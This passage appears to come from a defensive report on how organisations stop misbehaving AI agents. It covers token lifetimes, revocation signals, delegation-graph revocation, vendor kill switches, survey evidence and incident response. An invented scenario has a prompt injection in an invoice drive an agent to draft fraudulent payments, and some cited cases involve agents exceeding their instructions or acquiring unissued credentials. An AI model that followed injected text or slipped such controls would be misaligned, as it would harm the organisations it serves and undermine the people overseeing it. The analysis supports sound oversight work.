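- Detection is the time until someone, or some monitoring software, notices.
- Decision is the time until a person with the authority to stop the agent does so.
- Propagation is the time the order takes to reach the systems that must enforce it.
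- Remaining token life is the time for which those systems go on accepting tokens the agent already holds. It is zero if they refuse the tokens as soon as the order arrives.

Multiplying the window by the agent's call rate gives the number of calls it can make. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 calls a minute, detection takes 10 minutes and the decision takes 5. The table shows the worst case for each arrangement, in which the agent obtained a new token just before the administrator disabled it:

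| Arrangement | Detection and decision | Propagation | Remaining token life | Window | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | 15 min | 0 | Up to 60 min | 75 min | 1,500 |
| 5-minute token, checked locally | 15 min | 0 | Up to 5 min | 20 min | 400 |
| Revocation signal that takes 1 minute | 15 min | 1 min | 0 | 16 min | 320 |
| Revocation signal that takes 15 minutes | 15 min | 15 min | 0 | 30 min | 600 |

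The last row uses the longest delay that Microsoft mentions. A signal that slow gives worse protection than a five-minute token with no signal. The token rows somewhat overstate the average delay and number of calls, because a token is typically halfway through its life when the order comes. That gives 45 minutes and 900 calls for the 60-minute token, and 17.5 minutes and 350 calls for the 5-minute one.

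Shortening token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes prevents up to 1,100 calls and needs no new standard. After that, the wholesaler would gain more by halving the detection time, which would prevent 100 calls, than by moving to a one-minute signal, which would prevent 80. The agent makes 300 calls before anyone makes a decision, and improving tokens or signals can't prevent those.

This calculation is for a single agent working at a steady pace. If all forty of its sub-agents each made 20 calls a minute, they could make 12,800 calls even in the 16-minute window. One agent with a 28-hour token could make 33,900 calls if the signal never arrived.

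A count of calls is also only a rough guide to harm. Three hundred bad payment drafts do no damage if the person who releases payments catches them, but one call can send the customer list to a stranger. For actions like that, the wholesaler has to rely on permissions and approvals, because any switch would come too late.

### An agent on a person's account, or with its own keys

When an agent uses the clerk's account, disabling the account also locks out the clerk. CAEP offers a narrower option, because an event can name one session, or a user together with a device. The wholesaler could end the clerk's sessions on the laptop where the agent runs without logging the clerk out on the phone. This works if the agent has its own session. A browser agent shares the clerk's session, so ending it logs both out, and the agent may resume in the same browser when the clerk logs back in. The administrator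 should therefore end the agent's process first.

An agent with API keys at outside services is harder to stop, because someone has to log in to each service and delete the key. If the agent has keys at six services and deleting each one takes five minutes, the last key still works almost half an hour after the decision to stop the agent. That assumes someone has a list of the keys and the right to delete them. Any other programs that use the same keys will stop too.

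An organisation can avoid this with a gateway that supplies the keys itself, like the one South suggests for old software. MuleSoft's *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* describes a version that fetches each key from a secure store when a call needs it. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, claims that the gateway erases a key from its memory as soon as an administrator revokes access. With such a gateway, the administrator needs to block the agent in only one place. The organisation still has to replace any keys that an agent has already seen, because the agent may have copied them into a log or a file.

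### Sub-agents that are still running

Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the agents it started. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes its plan. The administrator also has to decide which sub-agents to stop, and the choice is less obvious when agents share them.

Suppose the wholesaler authorises both the invoice agent and a customer-service agent, and both use the same translation agent. The invoice agent also has forty sub-agents of its own. If the wholesaler withdraws the invoice agent's authority, those sub-agents should lose theirs too, but the translation agent should keep working for customer service.

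Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for this. They treat the agents as points in a network and each delegation as an arrow from one agent to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the wholesaler. Withdrawing one delegation should stop exactly the agents that have no path left:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

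- G is the whole network of delegations, and e is the one withdrawn.
- reach(G) is the set of agents that some path reaches.
- G \ {e} is the network without that delegation, so reach(G \ {e}) is the set of agents still reachable afterwards.
- The backslash between the two sets means "except", so T contains the agents in the first set that are not in the second.

In the example, T contains the invoice agent and its forty sub-agents. The translation agent is not in T, because a path still runs to it through customer service.

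Simpler rules stop too many agents or too few. Stopping an agent and everything below it would also stop the translation agent, an error that Liu and colleagues call over-revocation. Stopping only the agents in the wholesaler's own records would miss a sub-agent on the delivery service's computers, even if all of that sub-agent's authority came from the invoice agent. This second error, under-revocation, is more dangerous.

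Liu and colleagues ran 25 test cases of agent workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and repeated each 20 times. Two or more agents shared a helper in 13 of the cases, and in 8 of those the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation. Stopping everything below the withdrawn delegation was correct in 35.7% of them. Stopping only what one organisation could see was correct in 49.0%, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 withdrawals whose effects crossed a boundary.

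VERA's own rule was right every time by definition, because it was also the standard for judging the others. The others' failure rates are more informative, but they come from workflows the researchers designed and do not measure how often companies would encounter the problem.

In an emergency, an administrator may withdraw several delegations at once. A program that checks each withdrawal separately can leave the translation agent running after both its paths are gone, because each check counts the other path as still in place. In nearly 40,000 sets of two to four simultaneous withdrawals on randomly generated networks, this shortcut left at least one agent running about 21% of the time. Calculating the effect of all the withdrawals together avoids the error.

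VERA's prototype took about 2 milliseconds to work out which agents to stop in a network of 2,000, and a service needed less than half a second to check the signed evidence. However, VERA does not deliver the stop order to the services that must obey it, so the exposure window still includes propagation time and token life. The VERA paper suggests budgeting for the calls an agent could still make, calculated as its call rate multiplied by the sum of token life and propagation time. For the invoice agent with an hour-long token and no propagation delay, that comes to 1,200 calls after the decision to stop it.

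VERA also checks only whether an agent still has authority, while an incident may cast doubt on whether the agent can be trusted. If the invoice agent passed the malicious invoice to the translation agent, the translation agent still has a legitimate path from customer service, so the rule leaves it running with the attacker's text in its memory. An administrator who suspects this should stop the translation agent anyway. Liu and colleagues accept that cruder methods, such as cancelling everything one agent holds, suit cases like a stolen key.

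### Stopping halfway through a payment

Suppose the invoice agent makes two calls for each invoice, first to create a payment draft and then to mark the invoice as processed. If the administrator stops the agent between the calls, the draft exists but the invoice still looks unprocessed. When the agent restarts or a clerk takes over, either may create a second draft for the same invoice, and a person in a hurry might release both.

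The agent's log may not show whether an operation succeeded. If the administrator cuts the connection after the accounting system has created the draft but before the agent receives the reply, the agent has no record of success. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can repeat it. The wholesaler should therefore check the accounting system's records before anyone restarts the agent. It can also prevent most duplicates by giving each payment a unique reference, such as the supplier's number joined to the invoice number, and having the accounting system reject any reference that has already been used.

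Some products let customers choose how abruptly to stop an agent. MuleSoft describes a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts traffic at once. A soft stop avoids half-finished records, so it suits an agent that is looping or spending too much. It is the wrong choice after an attack, because the work in progress may include a fraudulent payment. MuleSoft sensibly advises customers to decide beforehand what each kind of stop should mean for each critical agent.

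Neither kind cancels work that the agent has already handed to another system. If the agent scheduled an email to a supplier for four o'clock, the mail server will send it unless somebody deletes it there.

### What the products do

In Entra, an administrator can disable a single agent identity or act on every agent created from the same blueprint. Microsoft's *Agent identities* gives the example of a company whose sales teams each run a copy of one sales assistant. An administrator can disable all the copies together, or withdraw one permission from all of them, because they share a blueprint. A Conditional Access policy can refuse tokens to broad categories of agents across the organisation, including agents that staff create later. The policy needs an additional licence, and Microsoft recommends running it in report-only mode first to see what it would block. An organisation that writes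 the policy during an incident will have no time for that test.

Okta describes its own kill switch in two different ways. Its announcement of a product range for agents says that a feature called Universal Logout for AI Agents can "instantly revoke all access tokens" and cut off an agent throughout the company. An Okta support article describes a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the associated authorisation server. The agent can then obtain no new tokens, but existing ones stay valid until they expire or an administrator explicitly revokes them. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, and the article advises customers who need a faster response to set up monitoring alerts and a written procedure. Both accounts could be true for a customer whose services all support logout signals. Administrators would be safer planning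 around the support article until their own tests show that the switch works faster.

MuleSoft sells a product named Agent Kill Switch, which works at a gateway. In its announcement, MuleSoft says that an operator can choose between four scopes:

| Scope | What would stop at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Request | One call, such as a single payment draft |
| Session | One clerk's conversation with the invoice agent |
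| Agent | The invoice agent for everyone who uses it |
| Tenant (the customer's whole account) | Every agent that the wholesaler runs through the gateway |

The announcement also claims that the switch simultaneously blocks a stopped agent at every model proxy (a relay between agents and a language model), and that a single "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact earlier state. Restoring the agent would not remove fraudulent drafts from the accounting system.

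MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* gives administrators steps for stopping an agent, but none for the other three scopes. An administrator has to apply the policy to each model proxy separately, and the switch blocks the agent only at proxies that have the policy. It works only on gateways that customers run themselves. If the wholesaler forgets one proxy, the stopped agent can still reach a model through it.

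The documented switch also depends on the tokens described earlier. It identifies an agent by a field in its token, for instance "act", and looks for an exact match in its list of blocked agents. If the invoice agent impersonated the clerk, the switch could not block the agent without also blocking the clerk.

A companion feature flags suspicious behaviour, such as leaks of personal data or attempts to gain more access, once an administrator has added rules. It never stops an agent by itself. A person reviews each flag and decides how to respond, so the exposure window still includes the time it takes to detect a problem and make that decision. By default, the feature waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same problem in the same agent, so a reviewer who misses the first alert may get no reminder while the invoice agent makes 1,200 calls.

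### One switch or several

Speed is the main argument for a central switch. If the invoice agent uses five systems and an administrator needs four minutes to stop it in each, stopping it everywhere takes 20 minutes, during which the agent can make up to 400 calls in the systems still open to it. Separate switches also require the administrator to know about all five systems. A central switch gives staff one procedure to learn and one record of who stopped what.

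Withdrawing an agent's access centrally also fits the way many organisations already manage access. South recommends that MCP servers leave authentication and authorisation decisions to a dedicated identity provider instead of building their own, and calls this particularly effective inside a single company. If a company already decides access in one place, it makes sense to withdraw it there too.

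A single kill switch is a single point of failure. Under RFC 7009, a program that receives a "service unavailable" reply to a revocation request should assume that its token still exists and try again later, so an outage at the authorisation server can delay an urgent revocation. An outage also disrupts introspection. When the accounting system cannot reach the authorisation server, it must either refuse every call, which stops healthy agents too, or accept tokens it cannot check. Refusing is safer for payments, but accepting tokens for a few minutes might be reasonable for an agent that only looks up prices.

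Shorter tokens increase this dependence. If the wholesaler's agents use five-minute tokens, a ten-minute outage at the identity provider stops all of them. With hour-long tokens, the same outage would interrupt only about a sixth, the ones whose tokens expire during it. This is why Microsoft presents fewer renewals as a benefit of its signals. A company can combine long tokens with signals to survive outages, but if a signal is lost, the agent can keep its access until the long token expires. For an agent that can move money, short tokens seem better, since interrupting an agent usually does less harm than being unable to stop it.

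The other serious objection is misuse. Someone who steals the account that controls the switch could stop every agent in the company, and an administrator could do the same by mistake. Lodderstedt and colleagues thought this danger was small for individual tokens, because an attacker who could revoke a token could do much worse by using it. That reasoning does not apply to a central switch, because someone who controls it may be unable to use any agent's access but can still halt the business. The damage also depends on what the agents do. Stopping the invoice agent delays some payments, but stopping one that reorders hospital stock could affect patients.

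These objections justify limiting the switch but not abandoning it. The wholesaler could let any member of its security team stop a single agent, since that is easy to reverse, and require two people to agree before stopping all of them. It should also keep a second way to stop its most dangerous agents that does not depend on the identity provider, such as removing the invoice agent's rights in the accounting system. Short-lived tokens add a further safeguard because they expire even if the switch fails, as long as the identity provider does not renew them.

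## What surveys show about coverage and about stopping agents

The evidence on coverage comes from surveys in which security and IT staff describe their own employers, as there is no public register of how companies manage their AI agents. Companies that sell identity or security software paid for most of these surveys.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) is the broadest of these surveys. The Alliance, a non-profit association that promotes security in cloud computing, ran the survey online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents and other software, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the results, which Baron (2026) reports in full. About 18% of respondents said their organisations used no AI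 agents, so some of the "unsure" answers below may come from people with no agents to manage.

### Which identities agents use

The Alliance asked how organisations typically represent an agent's identity when the agent performs an action. Respondents could choose several answers:

| Identity | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
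| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174%, so many organisations use more than one arrangement. The answers show that 64% of organisations did not name a dedicated identity as typical. This does not establish Baron's conclusion that most agents borrow an identity, because the survey counted organisations rather than agents. A company that has enrolled one agent and runs 500 on shared accounts could give the same answer as a company that has enrolled all 501.

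An agent can also have an identity without having permissions written for it. Only 18% of respondents said that an agent's own permissions typically determine its access. Another 25% named predefined rules or automation logic, 23% the permissions of the person making the request, and 11% a shared account, while 4% did not explicitly limit access and 16% were unsure. Relying on the requester's permissions is not necessarily wrong, since under delegation they should be one of the limits. But 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, although 53% of all respondents agreed only somewhat.

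Other surveys also found agents using borrowed and shared credentials. Strata, another identity software company, paid the Cloud Security Alliance to survey 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. The Alliance states that Strata helped write this questionnaire too. Of the respondents, 44% authenticated agents with static API keys, 43% with usernames and passwords, and 35% with shared service accounts.

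Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure. Okta surveyed 306 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives, with data finalised in June 2026, and found that 21% governed agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. Okta's respondents seem to have chosen one approach each, while the other two groups could choose several, which would explain much of the difference.

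### Who is responsible for them

When the Alliance asked which team is mainly responsible for how agents authenticate and reach systems, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, and 19% IT. Only 9% named the identity team, and another 9% said there was no clear owner. Strata reports a similar split: 39% named security, 32% IT and 13% a newer AI security function.

These answers describe departments, so they do not show whether each agent has a named person who answers for it, the owner test described earlier. A company could have a clear policy team and still have hundreds of agents whose makers have left. Baron also reports who would be held responsible if an agent did something unintended. Security or IT again came first with 28%, followed by developers with 25% and business or product owners with 18%, while 15% did not know.

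Organisations also apply controls unevenly. Only 22% of respondents said they applied their access control framework to agents very consistently. Another 32% said they did so mostly consistently and 18% somewhat consistently, while 14% did not apply it consistently at all and 14% were unsure. A third did not know how often their organisation replaced or refreshed its agents' credentials, and 9% said it rarely or never did.

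Half of the survey's respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for one typical agent takes at least a day, and 7% put it at more than ten days. Another 32% had no estimate. These estimates support the earlier point that effort discourages people from enrolling agents.

Organisations seem to handle the start of an agent's life better than the end. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (April 2026) is a survey for Token Security, which sells software for managing non-human identities. It found that 59% of organisations clearly documented an agent's purpose and 68% reviewed permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Only 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them.

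*AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey that the identity security company Delinea published in October 2026. Of the IT and security leaders questioned, 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. Some relied on employees to disconnect tools, and others left credentials active until an audit.

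### Whether anyone can trace an agent's actions

According to the executive summary of the Aembit survey, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish human from agent activity. This wording is inaccurate, because the question used a scale and the 68% is everyone except the 32% who chose the top answer, "very clearly". It can therefore include respondents who tell the two apart reasonably well.

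In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, though 44% agreed only somewhat. The two results are compatible because tracing an action to its initiator is a looser test. If the invoice agent impersonates the clerk, the wholesaler can trace a payment draft to the clerk without knowing which of them made it.

Stricter wording produces much lower figures. In the Aembit survey, 25% strongly agreed that they could trace an agent's actions. Strata found that 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor across all environments. In Delinea's survey, 36% of IT respondents said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. The questions and respondents differ, but it is a fair guess that between a quarter and a third of organisations can trace agents dependably,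 and that many more can do it some of the time.

### Whether organisations know which agents they have

In Okta's survey, 47% of security executives agreed that they could identify all the agents in their environment, 46% that they could control what agents connect to, and 45% that they could authorise what individual agents do. Fewer than 30% agreed strongly.

Strata used a stricter test and found that 21% kept a real-time inventory of active agents. This finding does not support its claim that nearly 80% of organisations running autonomous AI cannot say in real time what their agents are doing or who is responsible for them. A company that updates its list weekly lacks a real-time inventory, but it may have an owner on record for every agent.

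Confidence in visibility is a poor guide to actual visibility. In the Token Security survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility, yet 82% had discovered shadow agents (ones running without approval) in the past year. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least half were highly confident and had also discovered shadow agents. Some of that confidence may be deserved, since good detection tools find more unapproved agents.

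*2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), from Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data, covers 459 security, compliance and technology professionals surveyed in the second quarter of 2026. The survey asked about unapproved AI tools in general, and about 65% had discovered employees using them with company data. Kiteworks suspects that many of the rest could not see such use. As evidence, it says that organisations in the Middle East have the weakest detection and the lowest discovery rate. Elsewhere, however, the report gives the Middle East the highest discovery rate of any region, at 76%, so these data cannot support the argument, although it is plausible.

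### How organisations would stop an agent

The Alliance asked in the Aembit survey how organisations limit or revoke an agent's access, again allowing several answers:

| Means | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Disable the identity the agent uses | 49% |
| Revoke active session tokens | 49% |
| End the computing environment the agent runs in | 42% |
| Block further activity through workflow automation | 37% |
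| Remove or change access policies in real time | 33% |
| Manual review and intervention only | 21% |
| No clear mechanism | 7% |

Stopping an agent through the identity provider usually requires both disabling its identity and revoking its tokens. Based on the published shares, at most 49% of organisations do both. If the 28% who chose "manual only" or "no clear mechanism" chose nothing else, at least 26% do both, because everyone who disables identities or revokes tokens must then be among the remaining 72%.

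Baron calls shutting down the computing environment a blunt method, and treats the 42% who do it as a sign that identity controls are missing. But a company that uses it alongside the first two methods is better prepared than one that relies on the identity provider alone.

Of the respondents, 29% were very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, 35% were moderately confident, 20% slightly and 10% not at all, while 6% were unsure. Confidence again exceeded capability, since only a third could change an agent's access policies in real time.

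In the survey, 24% of respondents picked immediate kill-switch or revocation control as one of the capabilities that would most help them expand their use of agents safely. This figure does not measure how many organisations have a kill switch. Real-time visibility into agents' actions came first with 52%, followed by a clear separation between agents' and people's identities with 45%. Short-lived access for each task got 32%.

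Respondents may have ranked the switch low because most already believed they could revoke access. Putting visibility first also makes practical sense. Many of Delinea's respondents took a day or longer to detect their most recent case of an AI tool or agent reaching data outside its intended scope, and fewer than one in five detected it as it happened. At the 20 calls a minute assumed earlier, the invoice agent would make 28,800 calls in a day.

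### How quickly they think they could do it

In an Okta survey, 26% of security executives said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% said within hours, though Okta does not make clear whether the 55% includes the 26%. Another 5% said they could not identify or stop such an agent at all.

Okta presents these answers as evidence that investing in identity governance helps. Among organisations that rated their own governance as "advanced", 50% could revoke access within minutes and none was unable to stop an agent, whereas 18% of those that rated themselves "reactive" were unable to. The comparison is close to circular, because Okta defined "advanced" as having automated, real-time access controls, and respondents who chose that description would naturally also report fast revocation.

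ISACA (2026), an international association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, asked more than 3,400 of them a similar question, how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 56% did not know, 32% said within 60 minutes and 7% said longer. In an early release of the European answers, ISACA (2026) reported that 59% did not know and 21% expected to halt a system within half an hour. ISACA sells training and certification in AI governance, so it also has a commercial interest in the subject, but it does not sell kill switches.

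ISACA's sample includes many people, such as auditors and privacy officers, who may not know how fast their operations team can shut down an AI system, so an answer of "I don't know" doesn't mean the organization would be slow to do it. Among the 39% who gave a time, about four in five said an hour or less. The question also covers AI systems of every kind, so some respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot rather than an agent.

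ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that only 12% said they had such a process and tested it regularly. A "don't know" about whether a process exists is more worrying than one about timing, because people who would have to act in an incident ought to know whether instructions exist.

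### The 72% of banks said to lack a kill switch

Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company with many bank customers, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). As a much-simplified measure of preparedness, it asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" and offered four answers. Regulatory reporting of AI failures was chosen by 37.83% of respondents and model kill-switch protocols by 34.35%. The rest chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks.

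Each respondent had to name a weakest area, so the 34.35% who chose the kill switch could include people at banks with a tested switch and even better procedures elsewhere. Someone at a bank with no switch and no reporting process might have chosen reporting instead. The top two answers add up to 72%, but when each respondent picks one of four answers, the top two always total at least 50%, even if every bank is well prepared. The question was also about AI models, which in a bank include credit scoring and fraud detection, and several respondents may work for the same bank.

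The result was worded more strongly each time it was reported. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) wrote that 34.35% said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". The trade newspaper American Banker ran the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026). The survey supports the conclusion that bankers see stopping and reporting as weaker points than the other two options, but it does not show what share of banks lack kill switches or failure reporting.

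### Why estimates run from 5% to 79%

The highest figures come from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), which surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 60% had no AI kill switch. The report restates this as 60% who "can't quickly terminate" a misbehaving agent, which is a different claim, because a company without a product or procedure called a kill switch may still be able to disable an account in two minutes. Kiteworks' security chief, Frank Balonis, repeated the stronger claim in TechInformed (2026) and described businesses "reaching for a kill switch that does not exist".

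In different passages of its second survey report, Kiteworks puts the share that had deployed a kill switch at 30% and at 21%. For the 30% figure, Kiteworks defines a kill switch in a note as a formal, documented capability to end an agent's operations on demand, as distinct from automated session termination. The 21% may refer to automated termination, though Kiteworks calls both a kill switch.

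Kiteworks concludes that the gap has widened since its first survey, but it is far more likely that the two surveys used different samples or definitions. The reported share of organisations with a kill switch fell from 40% to 30% or 21% in about half a year. If the surveys were comparable, between a quarter and a half of the organisations that had one would have got rid of it while agents were spreading.

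The 30% figure for kill switches is also a share of the whole second sample, although only 64% of those organisations had deployed AI and the rest had no use for a switch. If every organisation with a kill switch had deployed AI, 47% of those using AI had one. Kiteworks says it used AI to analyse the data and help write both reports, and warns that this can introduce errors.

Set side by side, the figures that readers might take to mean "cannot stop an agent" measure quite different things:

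| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | 306 security executives, June 2026 | Cannot identify or stop a rogue agent | 5% |
| Baron, for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | No clear way to revoke access | 7% |
| Wolters Kluwer | 230 US bankers, April 2026 | Kill-switch protocols are the weakest of four areas | 34% |
| Help Net Security, on Delinea | IT and security leaders, published October 2026 | No automatic removal of access when a session ends | 42% |
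| ISACA | Over 3,400 audit, security and governance staff, early 2026 | Respondent does not know how fast the organisation could halt an AI system | 56% |
| Kiteworks, first survey | 225 security and risk leaders, late 2025 | No kill switch in place | 60% |
| Kiteworks, second survey | 459 security and compliance professionals, spring 2026 | No kill switch deployed | 70% or 79% |

One company could give honest, accurate answers that put it on both sides of this table. The wholesaler's administrators can disable the invoice agent in Entra, so they would tell Okta and the Alliance that they can stop it. They have never written the procedure down, so they would tell Kiteworks that they have no kill switch. Their auditor has never seen the agent stopped and would answer "don't know" to ISACA.

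The low figures count organisations with no means at all, and the high ones count organisations without a formal, documented means. Chance accounts for little of the difference. Even in a random sample of 228 people, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points either way. (Volunteers who answer a security survey are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger, but it is hard to see it stretching from 7% to 60%.)

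Most organisations with agents can therefore probably stop one somehow, but only a minority have prepared and practised doing so. ISACA's 12% is the best available estimate of that minority, though it covers all AI systems, not just agents. Kiteworks asked about a single control point to revoke an agent's access across all systems, as one of 19 capabilities behind its maturity score, but published no separate result for it.

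### Where the surveys agree, and what nobody measured

The surveys agree more on coverage than on kill switches if only the strongest answers are counted. In the Aembit survey, 17% were very confident that their agents had clearly defined identities and suitably limited access. In Strata's, 18% were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents. The shares with a real-time inventory, a formal way to retire agents and very consistent access controls were 21%, 21% and 22%. These figures come from three samples with three different sponsors, and all suggest that about a fifth of organisations have systematic control of their agents. Middling answers are much more common, so estimates of coverage depend on whether those answers are counted as successes or failures.

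The findings deserve some caution because companies that sell identity controls gain from evidence that such controls are missing, and their choice of questions can produce that evidence without any dishonesty. Delinea found that 99.7% of organisations had a formal policy on the data AI tools may access, while ISACA found that only 38% had a formal, comprehensive AI policy. Delinea's narrower question might explain some of this gap, but its size suggests that the two surveys sampled rather different workplaces. An earlier survey by Delinea (2026), of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, reported that 90% of organisations pressed security teams to loosen identity controls for AI, and formal policies may have little effect under that pressure.

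Strata's figures may also be out of date, because its respondents answered more than a year ago and companies have added many agents since. Nobody has asked the same kind of sample the same questions again, so the surveys cannot show whether coverage is improving.

Every survey figure for how long it takes to stop an agent is a respondent's estimate, not a measured time, and many of those respondents may never have tried. Kiteworks reports that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their ability to terminate an agent. Not all of the other 77% had tested it, since many had no kill switch to test. Delinea came closest to a measurement by asking about the most recent real case, but it asked about detecting agents rather than stopping them. A future survey could ask the 12% who run regular tests how long their last test took, from the decision to stop the agent to the last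 call accepted from it.

None of the surveys counted agents. Each percentage is a share of organisations or of respondents, and converting it into the share of agents covered requires knowing how many agents each organisation runs, including those it has not found. Suppose nine companies have ten agents each and have enrolled them all, while a tenth has 910 and has enrolled none. A survey would show that 90% of the companies enrol their agents, although 91% of the agents are unmanaged.

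## Incident response without a central way to stop agents

Incident response is the work an organisation does from when it suspects that something has gone wrong in its systems until it is satisfied that it has repaired the damage. The usual stages are detecting the problem, containing it so that the damage stops growing, removing the cause, restoring normal service and learning from what happened.

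NIST's older guidance divided incident response into four phases, starting with preparation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a version that follows NIST's general framework for managing security risk. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a consultant's guide, argues that the older phases assume a human intruder who steals a password, moves between systems and leaves traces.

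The stages of incident response work well enough for agents, but their order can be a problem. Microsoft lists containing an incident before investigating it among the principles that apply to AI incidents without change. That works when staff know what to switch off. If nobody enrolled the agent, staff have to investigate before they can contain anything.

### One incident, with and without a central switch

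At 09:00 in both versions of this invented incident, the invoice agent reads an invoice containing hidden text and starts drafting payments to a fraudster's bank account, making 20 calls a minute. At 09:30 the clerk notices a dozen drafts to an account nobody recognises and alerts the security team. At 09:35 the person on duty decides to stop whatever is making them.

In the first version, the wholesaler has enrolled the agent. The agent's name appears in the accounting log, and the directory lists the head of accounts payable as its sponsor. All its tokens last five minutes, and a gateway holds the one API key the agent needs, for an old stock system. The person on duty disables the agent's identity at 09:36, so its last token expires by 09:41. The agent has made at most 820 calls since it read the invoice.

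The other stages take the rest of the morning. Security staff look at what the agent read just before the first bad draft, find the invoice and remove the sender's messages from the mailbox. The clerk deletes the bad drafts, and the sponsor agrees to restart the agent with an empty memory. Afterwards the wholesaler restricts the agent to bank accounts already on file.

In the second version, a developer built the agent in the spring, never enrolled it, and left the company in October. The morning goes differently:

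| Time | What the responders do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | Open the accounting log | The drafts came from finance-batch, an account that several programs share |
| 10:05 | Compare the times of the drafts with the programs running on two servers | They find a program that is on nobody's list |
| 10:15 | Look for its owner | The developer has left, so the head of accounts payable takes the decision |
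| 10:25 | Ask the server's administrator to end the program | The drafts stop |
| 10:30 | Read the program's settings file | It contains five credentials |

By 10:25 the agent has made 1,700 calls, about twice as many as in the first version. The larger difference comes afterwards, because ending the program leaves its credentials working. The agent could read its own settings file, so the responders have to assume that it may have sent the contents to the attacker. Each of the five credentials needs a different person to revoke it:

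| Credential | Who can revoke it | What else stops | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh token for the clerk's mailbox | The identity provider's administrator | Nothing | 10:40 |
| Access to the delivery service | The clerk, after logging in there | Nothing | 10:50 |
| Password of finance-batch | The finance systems administrator | Supplier statements and the nightly backup, until someone enters the new password | 11:30 |
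| API key for the old stock system | The system's supplier, by telephone | The warehouse's stock screens | 15:00 |
| API key for the language model | The model provider, because the account was in the developer's name | Two small programs that used the same key | 10:00 the next day |

Anyone who copied the file at 09:00 could use the stock key for six hours and the model key for 25 hours. The responders also can't be sure the list is complete, since the developer may have stored other keys elsewhere.

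Robert Saul, who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, described similar problems at a NIST workshop in May 2026. According to Saul's *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, AI systems create service accounts, API keys, OAuth tokens and other machine credentials that never appear in the inventories responders use. When an attacker gets hold of one, responders can't tell what it gives access to, what its normal use looks like, how to revoke it or which part of the business will fail if they revoke it.

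That last gap makes disabling the account, the quickest remedy, dangerous. At 09:35 the responders could have disabled finance-batch and stopped the drafts within minutes, but nobody on duty knew what else depended on it. Saul reports that customers improvise containment during incidents and sometimes do more damage than the attacker. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend much more than they need to.

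In both versions, the wholesaler has an easier option, which is to tell whoever releases payments to hold them all until further notice. This doesn't stop the agent, but it keeps the money from leaving while the responders look for the agent.

### Stolen credentials and agents that exceed their instructions

Raunak and Cihon's NIST presentation *AI Incident Management* (2026) divides AI incidents into attacks on an AI system and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. For agents, the first group includes the theft of an agent's token, and the second includes an agent deleting files nobody asked it to delete. The wholesaler's incident counts as an attack because Raunak and Cihon classify prompt injection as one, even though the agent itself made every harmful call.

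When credentials are stolen, responders should revoke them first, since the thief no longer needs the agent. Revoking known credentials may not be enough when an agent has exceeded its instructions, because it may have picked up others that its operator never issued. Responders should then first stop the program or cut off its network access.

The following cases include both kinds:

| Case | What the thief or agent reached | How long it took to notice | How the access ended | Who could end it |
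|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Customer records of more than 700 organisations | Up to 12 days | All of Drift's tokens for the customer database revoked together | Salesloft and Salesforce |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | Stored API keys for model providers | Less than a day | Key by key | Each customer, at each provider |
| Meta, March 2026 | Internal and user data, visible to the wrong employees | About two hours, including the repair | Staff corrected the access settings | Meta |
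| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets and service credentials | A few days at Hugging Face, nine at OpenAI | Hugging Face replaced credentials; OpenAI stopped the agents | Two companies, for different parts |
| Australian health portal, June 2026 | Public files and some private ones | 54 days | OpenAI found the access in a later review | OpenAI for the agent, the portal's operator for the access |
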